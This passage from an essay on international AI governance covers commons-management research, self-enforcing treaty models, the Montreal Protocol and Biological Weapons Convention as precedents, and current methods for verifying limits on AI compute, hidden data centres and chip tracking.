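| Governments that respect the users' right to organise | Companies need antitrust clearance, while states have no government above them |
| Small bodies nested inside larger ones | Possible, with company, national and international checks |

Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found Ostrom's design principles well supported, but mostly in local communities. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and four co-authors listed what changes at global scale. States must consent to a treaty, so any of them can hold out for better terms. Conditions change faster. There is also only one planet to experiment on, whereas a village that sets a bad quota can copy a neighboring village's rules.

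Dietz, Ostrom and Stern added in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003) that shared resources are easier to govern when monitoring takes little effort, change is moderate, outsiders are easy to exclude, users support enforcement, and people often meet face to face. AI plainly changes too fast to meet the second condition. Frequent meetings make it easier for people to monitor one another, so personal ties have a practical role even in a system of rules.

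### One enforcer or several

Ostrom's principle of nesting implies that enforcement need not start with a world authority. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares local and global enforcement in a model based on the collective-risk game. A hundred players meet in groups of four. At least three members of a group must each give up 10% of their money, or everyone in the group may lose everything. Players can also pay a further 3% towards an institution that fines defectors 30%. A local institution needs one of the four group members to pay for it, while a global one needs 25 of the hundred players. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better.

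When the risk of loss was 20%, 56.6% of groups succeeded under local institutions, compared with 0.05% under a global one. When the risk was 50%, the success rates were nearly equal, at 97.6% and 95.3%.

At the lower risk, fear alone cannot sustain cooperation. A player whose contribution saves the group gives up 10% to avoid an expected loss of 20%, so contributing is worthwhile only if it has at least an even chance of making the difference. When three of four must contribute, that chance never rises above 44%. Fines can make contributing worthwhile, and local ones get started more easily. If 13% of players pay for enforcement, a defector has about a one-in-three chance of sharing a group with one of them, and the expected fine then equals the saving from defecting. A global institution with the same support fines nobody. Even if it gets started, it tends to collapse after it succeeds.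 Once everyone cooperates, the players who still pay for enforcement do worse than those who don't, so support falls and defection returns.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* that rewards worked even better. In the same setting, local institutions that rewarded cooperators instead of fining defectors raised the success rate from 56.6% to 99.87%. But the model puts no limit on the budget, and someone would have to fund the rewards, each of which is ten times what an enforcer pays in.

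These models share a weakness with LaCroix and Mohseni's, in that a failed group harms only itself. If one failure among the 25 groups brought disaster on all of them, and their results were independent, a success rate of 97.6% per group would avert disaster only about 54% of the time. With a rate of 56.6%, the chance would be less than one in a million. Local bodies may be a good way to begin enforcing rules, but someone must still deal with the worst performer. Berkes (2002), in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, draws a similar conclusion from decades of research on shared resources, finding that neither local nor higher-level management works well alone.

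Enforcement also has to be reliable. In the Wenzhou experiment, Jiang and colleagues set a fine of three units for giving nothing in a round and varied the probability of being fined between sessions. Giving nothing saved one unit, so the fine should have deterred players once its probability exceeded about one-third. In groups of five, it made a real difference only when the probability was above 80%. Players who gave nothing mostly underestimated their chance of being fined. All groups of ten reached the target when the fine was certain.

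### Treaties that states want to keep

Nobody can fine a powerful state without its consent. Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the chip-buying experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, therefore asks which treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. His book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) explains why such treaties often have few members.

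Suppose 20 states face a common danger. Each state that acts against it loses 10 units but gives all 20 states, itself included, 3 units each. A state acting alone would lose 7 units overall, so none acts. If all 20 acted, each would receive 60 units and lose 10, for a net gain of 50.

If three states agreed to act together, each would lose 1 (9 − 10). If four did, each would gain 2 (12 − 10). The group of four is stable, because if one left, the other three would stop acting and the one that left would get nothing. But a fifth state would get 5 (15 − 10) by joining and 12 by staying out, so the treaty stops at four members, although every state would be better off if all 20 joined.

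The result is more discouraging when more is at stake. The table keeps the cost at 10 and changes the benefit.

| Benefit to each state from each one that acts | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all 20 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 34 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 220 | 2,200 |

When each state's action is worth more, fewer treaty members are needed to make acting worthwhile, so more states can leave the work to others. Each state would act without a treaty only if the benefit exceeded 10.

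A minimum-participation clause can help. If the treaty takes effect only when all 20 states have joined, each state must choose between 50 and nothing. But a state may well guess that the others would drop the clause if it refused to join, because the remaining 19 could still get 47 each by going ahead. The state that refused would then get 57.

Trade measures make staying out of a treaty less attractive. Suppose an outsider loses 1 for every member that stops trading with it (we ignore the members' own losses). With four members, an outsider gets 8 and would get 5 by joining, so it still stays out. With eight members, it gets 16 and would get 17 by joining. Every remaining state then wants to join, and once all 20 are in, a state that left would get 38 instead of 50. The states now face something like an assurance game, in which each wants to join if enough others do. If the treaty takes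 effect only once eight states have ratified it, no state has to go first.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used both devices. It could take effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. In 1990 members added a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

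Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than AI. American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, and chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell. Cheating can also be detected by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising again. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

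The closest equivalent to Montreal's trade measures for AI is restricting access to chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let members keep using AI chips as long as inspectors can confirm that the use is safe. Exclusion could hurt because so few companies supply the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. But the United States already withholds many chips from China, so threatening to cut off access would have less effect. Offering China chips in return for inspections might be more effective, if American officials could be persuaded that the inspections work.

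### A promise without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any action against itself.

The United States had already given up its germ weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then secretly expanded their programme. Within a couple of years they set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

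In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the American ban, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors and found the meat explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union fell, he led a team that mapped where the victims had been on one day and showed that they had been in a narrow band downwind of the laboratory. Professional contact had helped spread a false explanation, which Meselson disproved once he could collect evidence on site.

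Inspectors might have struggled to settle the matter, since a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. Governments and companies could make the same objection to inspections of AI data centres.

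### What inspectors could check today

The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a harmless chatbot, so finding a data centre does not show what it is being used for. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must confirm both that declared work is what its owner says it is and that nobody is doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites.

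*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses which agreements states could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
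| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

On this assessment, Trump and Xi made their promise in the area that is hardest to verify. A rule about training would eventually be easier to verify, but it isn't yet.

Some checks need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were forbidden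 training runs and the software were right 95% of the time about both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would flag about 59 jobs, of which only 9 or 10 would be forbidden.

Inspectors may soon be able to check a chip's approximate location remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes doing this by timing the chip's replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Someone could still copy the chip's secret key and answer from elsewhere, so Scher and Thiergart want better protection against tampering first.

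It is much harder to confirm what chips are computing without exposing a company's models or a government's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short code, called a hash, for all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The hash does not reveal the data, but it would change if anyone altered them. The owner must later show that the work it declared would have produced the same traffic. Inspectors can also rerun random pieces of the declared work. If 1% of the pieces were false, checking 300 would find at least one false piece about 95% of the time.

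The repeat runs have to take place on computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips within a group of 128 could exchange data freely, but the group's link to the outside would have only enough bandwidth to send answers to users, too little to join a large training run.

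Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. That total of five and a half to eight years is much longer than the 6 to 12 months that Amodei's warning in September was about. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes the people working on such technology as a small group of engineers.

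David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a summary by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better verification tools would let the centres turn back on. An idle data centre is easy to check, but shutting it down stops its useful services as well as dangerous training. Better verification would reduce that loss and so make a pause easier to agree on.

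### Hidden chips

All these checks apply only to sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites are the weakest point in any agreement and become harder to find as dangerous models need less computing power. In one test with satellite images, a program recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones.

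How much a hidden site matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The 2025 draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. The last two columns are based on an assumed speed of 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, about 40% of an H100's top speed.

| Hidden H100 chips | How easy the site is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
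|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Visible to satellites unless someone disguises it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours | 10 months |

Satellites could help a lot with policing the higher limit, but they would be little help with the lower one. Yet a limit that is safe today may have to come down, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

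Tracking chips from the factory is more promising because so few factories can make them, but it would miss chips already in circulation. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of these and could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

People may report hidden sites that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying the methods closest to ready. If 200 people know about a hidden site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is only 18%, so smaller sites, which need fewer staff, are less likely to be exposed this way. The assumption of independence can also fail badly, as it did in the Soviet germ-weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on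 it, but most knew only their own part and all faced the same punishment for talking. The first senior scientist to expose it, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about 15 years after the programme's Biopreparat agency began.

Detecting a violation doesn't end it, either. The strategist Fred Iklé made this point about arms control in his 1961 article *After Detection – What?* A government that catches its rival may hesitate to say so because the evidence is uncertain, or because it would then have to restart a race it wants to avoid. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to a violation out of their analysis. In the calculation at the start of this section, inspection deters cheating only because the other party always responds. If it responded only half the time, catching 90% of cheats would deter no better than catching 45% and always responding, and no amount of trust would then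 be enough.

### Where inspectors come from

People who think personal trust matters greatly can fairly reply that somebody has to design the inspections, standards and crisis lines, and that rivals have to believe the design is honest.

Argentina and Brazil are a strong example. In the 1970s they were rivals, and both had secret nuclear programmes. Physicists' societies in the two countries called for mutual inspections in the early 1980s, and later that decade the presidents visited each other's once-secret plants. In 1991 the governments created a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. But by then both countries had replaced military rule with civilian government and wanted closer trade, so they had less to fear from each other.

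Seismologists did similar work on nuclear tests. From 1976, an international group that included Soviet and American experts met in Geneva to plan a worldwide network for detecting explosions, and then ran large trials of it. When governments negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests in the 1990s, much of the monitoring system was ready to build. The treaty has never come into force, but the network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

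Other arrangements grew out of fear or force. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when neither had much reason to trust the other. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council made it accept weapons inspectors, who exposed a secret germ-weapons programme despite years of lies and obstruction. Inspections can work without goodwill when someone can compel a country to accept them. Nobody can compel the United States or China, so each would have to agree to inspections and to how they are done.

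The Soviet government resisted inspectors on its soil for decades. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the arms treaties of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and spying, which needed no permission. It suggests limiting AI inspections to the largest data centres, where inspectors could check a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show what a chip is computing, so AI agreements will need the other side's consent to inspections sooner than missile treaties did.

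This gives professional trust a narrower task than hopeful people usually assign it. An American engineer has to believe that a meter she tested with Chinese colleagues measures what it should, and her government has to believe her, but she doesn't have to believe that the Chinese government means well. Chinese and Western scholars have begun working on this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) describes how overseers, technical proofs and monitoring built into infrastructure could each check a claim, and calls for research on verification that both countries can trust. The paper comes from the Safe AI Forum, which also organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so in this case scientific contact across borders did lead to work on verification.

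Such work could also shorten a negotiation. Before the next talks, engineers from both countries could draft a shared definition of an incident, which the AI channel still lacks. They could also test seals and meters on a small data centre that holds no secrets, with each side trying to cheat. If American engineers developed the equipment alone, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that it was built to spy on them.
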